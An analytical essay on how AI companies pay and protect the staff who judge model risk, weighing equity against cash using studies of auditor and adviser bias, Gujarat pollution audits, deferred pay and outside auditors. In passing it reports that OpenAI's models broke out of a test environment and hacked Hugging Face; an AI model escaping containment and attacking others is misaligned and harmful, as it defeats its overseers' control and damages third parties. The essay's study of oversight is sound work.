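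Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers who campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. The testimony doesn't include how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if the committee blocked a very profitable model.

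Most members of the committee are also responsible for the business. Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano attends the company's board meetings but has no vote. Most of the other Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. Two of the newest directors run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

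The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth close to $200bn. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent would cost the Foundation about $20bn of charitable money. Its directors would lose none of their own money, but like the mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville* they have an institution's budget to protect. Their temptation to avoid a delay may be weaker than the mayor's, because the Foundation planned to spend only about $1bn in its first full year of grants and a $20bn loss would not force it to cut any programme soon.

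The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had seen warning signs for weeks, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Overseers with no financial stake in a company can still miss a danger that staff with shares have noticed if they depend on the company for information.

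OpenAI's history also shows that employees with equity can overturn a decision by overseers who have none. In November 2023 the board, whose independent directors held no shares, used its legal power to dismiss Altman. This put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86bn. Most employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left. Employees may have backed Altman for reasons other than money, and an outside review later attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety.

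## Whether removing equity would make AI risk judgements less biased

Adam Scholl, whose 2024 essay on LessWrong called for AI companies to pay risk evaluators in cash, considers evaluators' equity an extreme conflict of interest. Scholl's argument makes four claims:

- The people who judge whether AI models are safe to build and release receive much of their pay in equity.
- A warning from them could reduce the value of that equity.
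- Having this money at stake biases their judgement.
- Paying them in cash would remove the bias.

The awards at OpenAI and Anthropic support the claim about pay, but the claim about warnings is only sometimes true. Scholl expects equity to lose value if a company stops building and releasing models, which is plausible for a long halt. But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a short one. An evaluator risks the most money by giving a warning that stops a finished and profitable model.

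The claims about bias and its cure concern psychology. Researchers have tested both, though not on people who work at AI companies.

### Bias in sincere judgements

Some evaluators might knowingly slant a report for money. Scholl's argument also has to cover evaluators who intend to be honest, and it would fail for them if people could set their own interests aside.

Moore and colleagues investigated this in their 2010 experiments by giving 139 professional auditors five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the second. The gap is modest, but the cases were hypothetical and the auditors had reasons to be strict. They had all recently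 joined their firm from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The researchers then separated pay from other sources of bias. They put 112 volunteers in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of an internet company and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients on the price, then gave the researchers a private valuation, earning extra if it came within $3m of the $14m estimated by a panel of professors. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6m on average and buyers' agents at $9.8m, although they had all read the same documents.

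Some agents received a fixed $9, some earned more if the price moved in their client's favour, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. This is only weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because each combination of role and pay had about nine agents and the sums were tiny. It is better evidence that a fixed fee doesn't make people impartial, since agents with nothing to gain were biased too.

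The agents also misjudged their own bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13m on average, but their valuations were $4.2m below the experts'. In a third experiment, in which every agent received a fixed fee, 57 per cent bet that their valuation was within $1.5m of the experts' figure, but only 25 per cent were right.

Some AI company staff defend holding equity by looking at their own motives. One Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong that the money did not noticeably weigh on them when they argued for measures that would cost the company. The employee may be right, but people who are biased often report the same thing. The employee also acknowledged other pressures, including their social circle and the wish to keep a prestigious job.

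### Debaters and advisers

People can come to believe a position just because they were told to defend it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 competitors at four international debating tournaments, where the organisers assign each team a side at random. After the debaters had prepared for 15 minutes, but before the debate began, the researchers paid them for accurate estimates of how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Debaters on opposite sides differed by 7 percentage points, each leaning towards the facts that helped their case. They also disagreed by 6 points about which side would win the same debate in other rooms.

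Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour narrowed the gap in factual beliefs only slightly, to about 5 points, and did not reduce the gap in confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no statistically significant effect on either gap. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts, but not about their side's chances.

The debaters' bias was about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this may be because journals favour striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed. The gap is a reason to expect smaller effects in workplaces than in laboratories, although an evaluator spends years in a role and a debater only minutes.

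Their review also includes an experiment in which money was the only source of bias. Gneezy and colleagues (2020) asked 900 online workers to advise a client about two investments, one of which paid the adviser a commission. Some learned about the commission before examining the investments and others afterwards. Those who knew beforehand were 34 percentage points more likely to think the client would prefer the investment that paid the commission. The workers weren't paid for stating their beliefs accurately, so some may have reported a belief that excused their advice. But if the order matters this much, AI evaluators are in the worse position, because they know about their shares long before they see a new model's test results.

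Money does not always affect beliefs, though. In the experiment described earlier, a volume bonus led Indian loan officers to approve more loans but hardly changed their private risk ratings.

These experiments suggest that money can bias sincere judgement, and that loyalty to an employer or client can bias it even without money. AI evaluators usually have both shares and an employer that wants to release its models. If loyalty produces much of the bias, removing the shares will help less than the commission experiment suggests. But the laboratory payments were a few dollars and the stakes at AI companies can be millions, so the experiments can't rule out that money has a much larger effect there.

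### After the incentive ends

Even if equity biases judgement, taking it away may not restore impartiality. In Chen and Gesche's (2016) *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, advisers recommended one of three risky investments to a client who did not know the odds. The riskiest was designed to appeal to few people. More than half of the advisers recommended it when they earned a small bonus for doing so, and almost none did without the bonus.

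The researchers then stopped the bonus. Advisers chose an investment for themselves and made a recommendation to a second client.

| Share choosing the riskiest option | Never offered a bonus | Offered a bonus the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to the first client | Almost none | More than half |
| Own investment, no bonus | Just under 10% | Almost three times as many |
| Recommendation to the second client, no bonus | Almost none | 30% |

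Up to three-fifths of the bias remained after the incentive ended. The advisers' own investments suggest that many had come to believe the risky option was better, since they had nothing to gain by choosing something they thought was worse.

Chen and Gesche attribute this to self-image. An adviser who keeps recommending the risky option after a bonus ends avoids having to admit that the money changed the advice. Britain had banned commissions on financial advice, and they suggested that people who had earned commissions for years might not change their advice quickly. The experiment had only 99 participants, and it measured the effect once, so it does not show how long such a bias lasts.

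An AI evaluator could face a similar problem. Suppose someone has approved three models while holding shares, and the company then buys the shares back and switches to cash pay. If a fourth model has the same weaknesses as the third, calling it dangerous means admitting that the third approval was probably wrong, so the evaluator has a reason to stay lenient even though no money depends on it. A recruit paid in cash from the start has no such record to defend, and the advisers who had never been offered a bonus almost never recommended the risky option. Cash pay should therefore reduce bias more in new evaluators than in those who have already judged models while holding equity.

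### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that new incentives can make real professionals more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor, as an issuer hires and pays a rating agency.

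*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that had to submit audits from private firms in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned half of the plants in each region to a new audit system that differed from the usual one in several ways.

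| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Size of the fee | Negotiated, often less than honest measurement costs | Fixed in advance, enough to cover measurement and a modest profit |
| Checks on readings | Very few | Another agency repeats a random 20% without warning |
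| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate readings from the second year |

According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the usual system reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but 59 per cent actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Some auditors probably took no readings, because plants often paid them less than the readings would have cost.

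The new system made the reports much more accurate. Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported that a reading met the standard in 29 per cent of cases, and the new system cut this by 23 percentage points. Auditors under the usual system also understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. Reported pollution was 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher under the new system, which closed 50 to 70 per cent of that gap. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

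The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers measured emissions at all the plants about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants reduced pollution most. The regulator punished large breaches most harshly, so these plants faced the largest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one achieved. Auditors may have told the truth because plants could no longer replace them, because another agency might check their readings, or because they did not want to lose a better fee. Comparisons between the two years suggest that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately.

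Replacing an AI evaluator's equity with cash would copy only a small part of this package. The evaluator's pay would no longer depend directly on the result, but the company would still choose and pay the evaluator and could still dismiss them. The change also wouldn't ensure that anyone repeated the tests. The Gujarat results therefore support changing who controls evaluators and checks their work more than changing how the company pays them.

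The type of dishonesty was also different. Auditors who invented readings knew they were lying, and another agency could expose them within a few weeks by measuring the same chimney. This may explain why auditors who had worked under a corrupt system for years changed their reports so quickly, while many of the advisers in Chen and Gesche's experiment did not. A second team can repeat a test of whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack, but not a forecast that the model won't cause a catastrophe, so sincere bias can distort such forecasts the most. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* credits the study with helping to prompt changes in regulation there.

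### Warnings that cost the person who gives them

Some people argue that evaluators should hold equity because it makes their warnings more convincing. Managers know that an evaluator who stands to lose $600,000 by recommending a pause is less likely to do so over a vague worry. This makes the recommendation a costly signal, an action that people would be unlikely to take unless they meant it.

Suppose one model in ten is seriously dangerous. The table uses invented warning rates to compare evaluators who lose nothing by warning with evaluators who lose a lot.

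| | Warning costs nothing | Warning costs $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators warn when the model is dangerous | 90% | 70% |
| Evaluators warn when it is not | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous after a warning | 25% | 61% |
| Chance that it is dangerous if nobody warns | 1.6% | 3.4% |

Whether warnings from evaluators who hold shares are better depends on how managers respond. If managers delay a release only when danger is more likely than not, they will ignore every warning from the cash-paid evaluators but act on those from the evaluators who hold shares, and so catch seven of the ten dangerous models in every hundred. If managers delay whenever the chance of danger is above 20 per cent, they will catch nine of the ten by acting on the cash-paid evaluators' warnings, but will also delay 27 harmless models. The argument for equity is therefore strongest at companies whose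 managers are hard to persuade.

The cost of warning also makes approval less reassuring. In the example, a model approved by an evaluator who holds equity is about twice as likely to be dangerous as one approved by an evaluator with nothing to lose. This is a serious drawback because most evaluations end in approval. Bias makes it worse, because an evaluator who has sincerely reasoned away a danger gives no warning, and that silence doesn't make other evaluators' warnings more convincing.

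One participant in the discussion of Scholl's essay replied that a sound process would make the cost of a warning irrelevant. An evaluator would estimate the risk, and the company would take an action it had chosen in advance for that level. The person who had raised the objection agreed, but doubted that AI companies would have such a process and thought it would be hard to set the right actions in advance. They still concluded that AI companies should pay their risk evaluators in cash.

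Evaluators with no equity can still show that they believe their own judgements, by resigning and losing their salary or by risking their professional reputation on an unpopular estimate. Outsiders often suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger to advertise their products, so they may find a critic with no shares easier to believe. Inside the company, though, colleagues may be more easily persuaded by an evaluator whose own shares will also lose value in a pause.

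### Belonging to the company

A related objection is that evaluators with the same kind of pay as everyone else seem like ordinary colleagues. Other staff may feel some loyalty to them and be less likely to see them as a rival group opposed to the company. That could help evaluators get support when a warning threatens the value of everyone's shares.

This is plausible, and employees' support is worth having in a company where they could overturn the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive. But the closeness that earns trust can also bias judgement. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their clients even though they worked for a fixed fee. The average bias was $1.4m among agents who never met their clients and $3.5m among those who did, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Engineers may also accept and trust evaluators who don't own shares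 if the evaluators eat lunch with them, understand their work and have found real faults in earlier models.

### Stakes that remain under cash pay

Cash pay does not remove the evaluator's financial interest in keeping the job. Suppose that a warning which costs an evaluator $600,000 in share value also raises the chance of losing the job by five percentage points, and that a replacement job would pay $1m a year less for three years. The expected cost of the warning is

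$600,000 + 0.05 × 3 × $1m = $750,000.

If the same total pay were all in cash, the cost of speaking up in this example would fall to $150,000, removing four-fifths of the financial reason to stay silent. Paying in cash would also remove a shareholder's selfish reason to look for danger.

Other motives are harder to measure. An evaluator who often delays releases may lose influence, and colleagues may come to see them as an obstacle. Evaluators also know what their managers hope to hear. *Do we advise as one likes?*, by Luo, Zhang and Pan, found that advisers in an investment game with 346 participants shifted their advice towards what the person they were advising already thought. A manager who makes clear that a model should ship can have this effect without offering anyone money.

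Some contributors to the LessWrong discussions think that spending every day with people who believe in the company distorts judgement more than equity does. Scholl's supporters can accept this and still want cash pay, since removing a source of bias can be worthwhile even if it isn't the largest. But if these contributors are right, a company that changes only pay should expect much of the bias to remain.

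Belief in the company's mission may be the hardest to separate from judgement. Many people join AI companies because they think a careful developer at the frontier makes the technology safer. They may fear that the world would become more dangerous if their company paused and a careless rival did not. They may be right, and an evaluator who takes this into account is not necessarily biased. But the belief is also convenient for the company, and it gives evaluators an unselfish reason to find a model safe enough.

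Selection adds to these pressures, though the staff are not simply optimists about AI. One researcher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 had written that its technology had at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future. People with such views may be pessimistic about AI but optimistic about their own employer, and an evaluator's work depends heavily on their view of the employer.

Paying cash instead of equity could slightly reduce the selection of people who are optimistic about the company. Suppose a company offers $1m of shares to two candidates who each have an $800,000 cash offer elsewhere. One thinks the shares have a 5 per cent chance of becoming worthless and the other thinks the chance is 30 per cent. If neither expects the price to change otherwise, the shares are worth $950,000 to the first candidate and $700,000 to the second, so only the first accepts. If the company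 offers $1m in cash, both accept.

Some of the pressures that would remain without equity encourage caution. People tend to blame advisers more for losses than they credit them for gains, and an evaluator whose name is on an approval may fear blame if the model causes harm. Rating agencies became stricter after Dodd-Frank without becoming more accurate. An evaluator who holds no shares but strongly fears blame could do the same.

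### The likely size of the effect

Removing equity would probably make evaluators somewhat more willing to report danger and slightly more likely to recognise it. The effect on reports should be larger, because people can change what they say as soon as the reward changes. The Gujarat auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed, but switching evaluators to cash pay alone would be a much weaker reform than the one in Gujarat.

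Removing equity would probably have a modest effect on sincere estimates, especially at first. Ending the bonus in Chen and Gesche's experiment removed somewhat more than two-fifths of the bias, and those advisers had no employer, colleagues or mission encouraging the same bias. For staff who have already approved models while holding shares, cash pay would probably remove less than half of whatever leniency they have. It could remove more for new recruits. Nobody has measured how large that leniency is at AI companies, so the absolute size of the effect is unknown.

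A modest effect could still matter. The gap between the two sides in the debating study implies that taking a side moved a debater's estimate by about 3.5 percentage points from a neutral view. That is small when the neutral estimate is 50 per cent, but if a company will release a model only when the estimated chance of serious harm is below 5 per cent, the same shift would lead it to release a model that a neutral evaluator put at 8 per cent. Nobody knows whether bias is as large for rare disasters as for the debaters' questions. But evaluators with a stake in approval would feel most pressure in cases near the limit, like the loan officers who re-entered customers' data when an application missed the pass mark by one notch.

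## Pay designs for people who judge AI risk

Scholl's proposal to pay evaluators in cash is one of several policies an AI company could adopt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared four of these policies in a reply to Scholl in late 2025, as he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models.

| Policy | Safety staff receive | Other staff receive |
|---|---|---|
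| No equity for anyone | Cash | Cash |
| Cash at parity | Cash worth as much as their colleagues' pay | Cash and equity |
| Lower pay | Much less than their colleagues | Cash and equity |
| Informal pressure | The same offer, but colleagues expect them to refuse the equity | Cash and equity |

Carlsmith thought lower pay would make safety work less attractive than work on more capable models, especially to people who care about both safety and money, as he suspected many strong researchers do. Informal pressure to give up equity has the same drawback. It also probably removes equity from the wrong people, since those who give up millions on principle may be the ones whose judgement the money would have affected least.

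He decided to accept the equity for the time being, provided he stayed long enough for it to vest. He thought the conflict of interest was real, because money can bias an evaluation and an employee who sees a danger clearly may still prefer what is good for shareholders. But he would not casually turn down so much money. He wanted to donate some of it, and he valued the security and the freedom to change careers, fund his own projects and help his family. He was unsure which policy would be best for the industry, and noted that people on cash salaries also have reasons not to annoy their employer. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall, and to reconsider if his role or the situation changed.

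This plan depends on Carlsmith noticing when to give up the shares, and people judge their own bias poorly. Waiting can also make the decision harder, because giving up the shares costs more if the holding grows.

### Cash of equal value

Replacing all of OpenAI's 2025 stock awards with cash would have cost about $6bn. Replacing them for 100 evaluators and their managers would have cost about $150m at the average award. A company can raise that money by selling investors the shares it would otherwise have granted, which costs existing shareholders about as much as the grants would have.

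The policy should cover the people who run the tests, those who set the pass marks, and any manager who can change the conclusions. One contributor to the discussion of Scholl's essay pointed out that the company would first have to define who makes the risk judgement, and that staff would find it harder to move in and out of the role.

Cash and shares worth the same on the day of the award may not stay equal in value. Someone who took cash from Anthropic in January 2026 would have missed a roughly fourfold rise in the shares by November. Paying evaluators in a broad share fund would let them benefit from general economic growth, but it would not match a rise like that. Evaluators could also use their cash to buy shares in a listed employer, so the policy needs a trading ban like the Federal Reserve's. The ban should also cover rival AI companies and chip makers, because their shares may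 fall after an alarming discovery too.

### Forced sales and blind trusts

Paying evaluators in cash doesn't remove their stake in shares they already own. A company could require anyone joining its evaluation team to sell their vested shares and could convert their unvested awards to cash at the current price. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so OpenAI would have to buy them back or arrange a buyer. The sale may also bring forward a large tax bill. US officials who sell to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone that tax, but private employees can't.

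Letting evaluators choose when to sell their equity can create a new conflict of interest, because one who has just seen an alarming test result would gain by selling before anyone else learned of it. A sale schedule fixed in advance removes that choice, but the evaluator still has a reason to keep bad news quiet until the last sale.

An evaluator who puts $6m of Anthropic shares into a blind trust knows that the trust holds Anthropic shares until the trustee sells them. US government ethics rules therefore treat officials as having an interest in the assets they put into a trust until the trustee reports disposing of them. So a blind trust removes an evaluator's conflict of interest only when the trustee sells the shares, which takes longer than selling them directly.

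Evaluators could instead commit their shares irrevocably to charity. According to one Anthropic employee, the company matches early employees' gifts three to one, for up to half of their equity. If it matches in shares, a $3m gift becomes $12m, and a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost the charities $1.2m. An evaluator who cares deeply about those charities might find that harder to accept than the $300,000 they would have lost had they kept the shares.

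### Deferred pay and the conditions for forfeiture

An AI company could also copy the banks by deferring shares for many years and cancelling them if the holder concealed a danger. The rule would cover executives and senior managers who decide on releases, since they have the most pay to defer and the most power to hide a problem.

Forfeiture deters people only if the harm comes to light while the pay can still be taken back, investigators can trace the harm to a person, and courts and money worth recovering still exist afterwards. Bank failures usually leave courts and money intact, but AI harms vary more in this respect.

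| Harm | Comes to light in time? | Traceable to a person? | Courts and money left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager conceals a failed safety test | Often, if a colleague reports it or another team repeats the test | Yes, if the company keeps test records | Yes |
| Attackers break in after a manager ignores warnings | Usually within months | Often, if the warnings were in writing | Yes |
| Criminals use a model for fraud | Often | Rarely | Yes |
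| Users come to harm gradually | Perhaps after years | Rarely | Usually |
| A global catastrophe | Too late | Perhaps | No |

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models meets the timing condition because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a detailed report on it the month after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

Tracing harm to a person is harder when an AI agent acts for several parties. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this the "many hands" problem and give the example of an agent, based on Anthropic's model, that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Responsibility could lie with the model's developer, the people who set up the agent or the staff who took advantage of it. If a similar failure cost $1bn, a board would struggle to show that one executive deserved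 to lose a bonus.

Forfeiture would be no penalty in a global catastrophe, because nobody would be left to enforce it or want the money. It also adds no penalty if a disaster only bankrupts the company, since the deferred shares would already be worthless.

The board can avoid some of these limits by cancelling pay for concealment itself, before any harm occurs. Suppose an executive has $20m of unvested shares, and hiding a failed test would raise their value by 10 per cent, or $2m. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the concealment comes to light, and the board then cancels the shares half the time, the executive should expect to lose

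0.4 × 0.5 × $20m = $4m,

so honesty pays better. If the board acts only one time in five, the expected loss falls to $1.6m and concealment pays better again. Banks' reluctance to use malus suggests that the lower figure is more realistic, unless someone outside management makes the decision.

Making executives liable for hiding bad test results also gives them a reason not to order the tests, so the rule would have to punish skipping a required test as severely as hiding bad results. Deferring shares gives executives a stake in the company's growth for longer, whereas deferred cash would put the same amount at risk without rewarding a rise in the share price. The contract should list the acts that trigger forfeiture, so that the company can't use it against staff who speak to outsiders.

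Another contributor to the discussion proposed "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. This would remove the reward for a success that harms others. But one evaluator's caution would hardly change the chance of a payout, and staff and the company could disagree for decades about whether the condition had been met.

### Bonuses tied to safety measures

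A bonus can also reward safety directly, for instance by paying executives more when their company has fewer accidents. Transocean, the drilling company that owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, did this in 2010. That April the rig exploded, killing eleven workers, nine of them Transocean's, and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The next year Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistics. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for executives' cash bonuses, and they received about two-thirds of the maximum for that part. After an outcry, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

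One of Transocean's two measures was the number of recordable incidents per 200,000 hours worked. Suppose a company has 18,000 staff who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 180 blocks of 200,000 hours in total. Nine deaths would raise its incident rate by 9 ÷ 180 = 0.05, and nine fewer cuts that need stitches would offset them. The rate is informative about everyday injuries, which are common, but tells directors almost nothing about the risk of a blowout. Transocean's directors could have overridden the formula. The year before, they had withheld all executive bonuses after four deaths.

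An AI company that paid its staff for a low number of reported incidents could make the same mistake. Refusals of harmful requests are easy to count, and there may be thousands of them for every test of whether a model would sabotage its developers. Staff could also lower the number by testing less or by classifying incidents as minor.

Companies that include AI in executive pay mostly reward its use. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reviewed about 2,500 US proxy statements from 2026 and found 58 companies, about 2 per cent, whose executive incentives involved AI. Only 12 per cent of the 58 used an explicit AI measure. One industrial company based about 5 per cent of its annual bonus on AI adoption, replacing an environmental and social measure. The review's closest example to a safety incentive is one executive's personal goal, which includes setting guidelines for AI use and managing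 the risks. These findings show that boards have little experience of measuring AI safety for pay, but not how AI developers pay their executives, because most of the 58 companies use AI rather than build it.

### Pay for accurate forecasts

An evaluator's job is partly to predict, so a company could pay for accurate predictions. Suppose the evaluator reports a probability p that a model will cause some specified harm within a year, and x is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The company pays a bonus of

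B × [1 − (p − x)²].

If the evaluator really believes the probability is q, the expected value of (p − x)² is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is smallest when p equals q. Honest reporting therefore earns the highest expected bonus, whatever the evaluator believes.

But the incentive is very weak for unlikely events. Suppose the company releases models only if the estimate is below 5 per cent, and an evaluator who believes the risk is 8 per cent reports 4 per cent. If B is $100,000, the lie costs the evaluator an average of 0.04² × $100,000, or $160. To outweigh the $600,000 that a warning cost the evaluator in the earlier example, B would have to be $375m.

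The forecasts also take too long to check. A company releasing five models a year would release 25 in five years. On average, two of those would be harmful if the true risk were 8 per cent and one if it were 4 per cent, so the company could not tell a careful forecaster from a lenient one in that time. Nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction, and a warning that stops a release can't be scored because nobody finds out what the model would have done.

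Paying for accuracy works better on questions whose answers can be checked soon, as the Gujarat auditors' readings could be. A company could ask forecasters whether a second team will get the same test result, or whether outsiders will break a model's safeguards within a month. Such questions are imperfect proxies for the real danger, and forecasters must not be able to influence the answers.

### Rewards for warnings

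A company or government could pay people for giving a warning instead of reducing what they lose by giving one. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases that they help to bring. AI companies already do something similar for technical faults. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists bug bounties, payments to people who find flaws, among its safeguards against misuse.

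A reward has to be large to offset a big shareholding. If a warning would cut the value of an evaluator's shares by $600,000, and outsiders would confirm half of all sincere warnings, a reward paid only for confirmed warnings must exceed $1.2m. But an evaluator with no shares and a 5 per cent chance of being right would expect to gain $60,000 from a warning they hardly believed. Like the old bounties for convictions, large rewards for warnings could produce too many alarms.

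The most valuable warnings can also be impossible to confirm. If a company withdraws a model in response to a warning, the predicted disaster does not happen, and sceptics can say it never would have. Rewards therefore work better for reports of concealed test results and broken safeguards, which an investigator can check, than for predictions of catastrophe.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested paying evaluators nothing until they were proved right and then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude people without other income and leave the rest open to influence by anyone who offered them money in the meantime.

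### Payment by an outside body

Besides relying on their own employees, AI companies hire outside evaluators to judge their models, usually under private contracts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait for a period before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. They also call for an oversight body that can withdraw auditors' accreditation, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

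Anthropic's policy bars anyone who reviews its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. The ban also covers the reviewers' organisation and everyone above them in it. Reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. The rule on financial interests dates from July 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares. Now that they are listed, a reviewer who owns an index fund that buys them could break the rule unless Anthropic exempts diversified funds, as US government ethics rules do.

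These rules cover few people and apply on few occasions. Anthropic must hold a full external review only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits information an outside expert would need, or if the trust asks for one. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy doesn't limit the shares either may own, so the people with the least power over the decision face the strictest limits.

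Foundations can pay evaluators so that AI companies don't have to, but some foundation money depends on those companies' success. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research as well as METR. Redwood runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed.

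Suppose a foundation has $10bn, of which $6bn is in AI shares, and gives an evaluator $36m. A report that cut the value of those shares by 10 per cent would cost the foundation $600m, nearly seventeen times the grant. This can matter even if the foundation puts no pressure on the evaluator, because staff who hope to renew their grant can do the same calculation. Foundations that fund evaluators could sell their AI shares first, or commit the grant for several years so that the evaluator doesn't soon have to please them to get it renewed.

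An insurer would have the opposite interest, since it loses money when a model causes harm. Trout recommends that governments require AI companies to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer that the policyholders own. It could inspect the companies and charge careless ones more. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. A single insurer for the whole industry would have no competitors to undercut, but the AI companies would own it. It also could not lose more than its assets, so, like the companies, it would be indifferent to how much larger a disaster was beyond that point.

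A government could instead charge every developer a levy and assign evaluators at random, which would come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. But officials would then control the evaluators' budget, and a government keen to win a technological race might prefer lenient evaluators.

### Protection from dismissal

Evaluators can still lose their jobs under any of these pay designs. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

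OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. But it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

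The three give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three also gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from the material he shared while working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruitment and had asked the IT department to remove that access. By their account, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

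Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The reasons given to Korbak and Wang concern separate events, which fits OpenAI's description of several violations better than it fits a single motive. But OpenAI has not published the rules it says they broke, and the researchers say the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it. The researchers also worry that colleagues no longer know what they may say to outside auditors. That uncertainty could discourage warnings even if all three dismissals were justified, and cash pay would not reduce it.

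In the earlier example, a warning cost the evaluator $600,000 in share value, and dismissal would cost $3m in pay. By this rough comparison, job protection is worth more than removing the shares only if the warning raises the chance of dismissal by more than 20 percentage points. Most internal warnings seem unlikely to raise it that much, so for long-serving staff with millions in shares, the shares are probably the larger problem. Job protection matters more for new recruits paid in cash, because dismissal is the main threat they face. Unlike a loss in share value, dismissal also removes the person who objected and lets managers choose the replacement.

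A company could give evaluators fixed terms of three or four years, written reasons for any dismissal, and a hearing before overseers who hold no shares, with full pay until the hearing ends. Lifetime tenure like a judge's would be excessive because skills in this field go out of date within a few years. The company's protections would also cover careless evaluators for a while, and managers could get around them by leaving an evaluator out of meetings.

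SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, bars large developers from retaliating against risk staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff who report breaches of the policy, and lets them report anonymously.

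### Founders

None of these pay designs works well for founders, whose wealth comes from shares they already own. At the November listing price, the holdings of Anthropic's seven co-founders were worth about $139bn in total. That is far too much for the company to replace with cash, and the founders' annual pay is too small by comparison for deferral or malus to matter.

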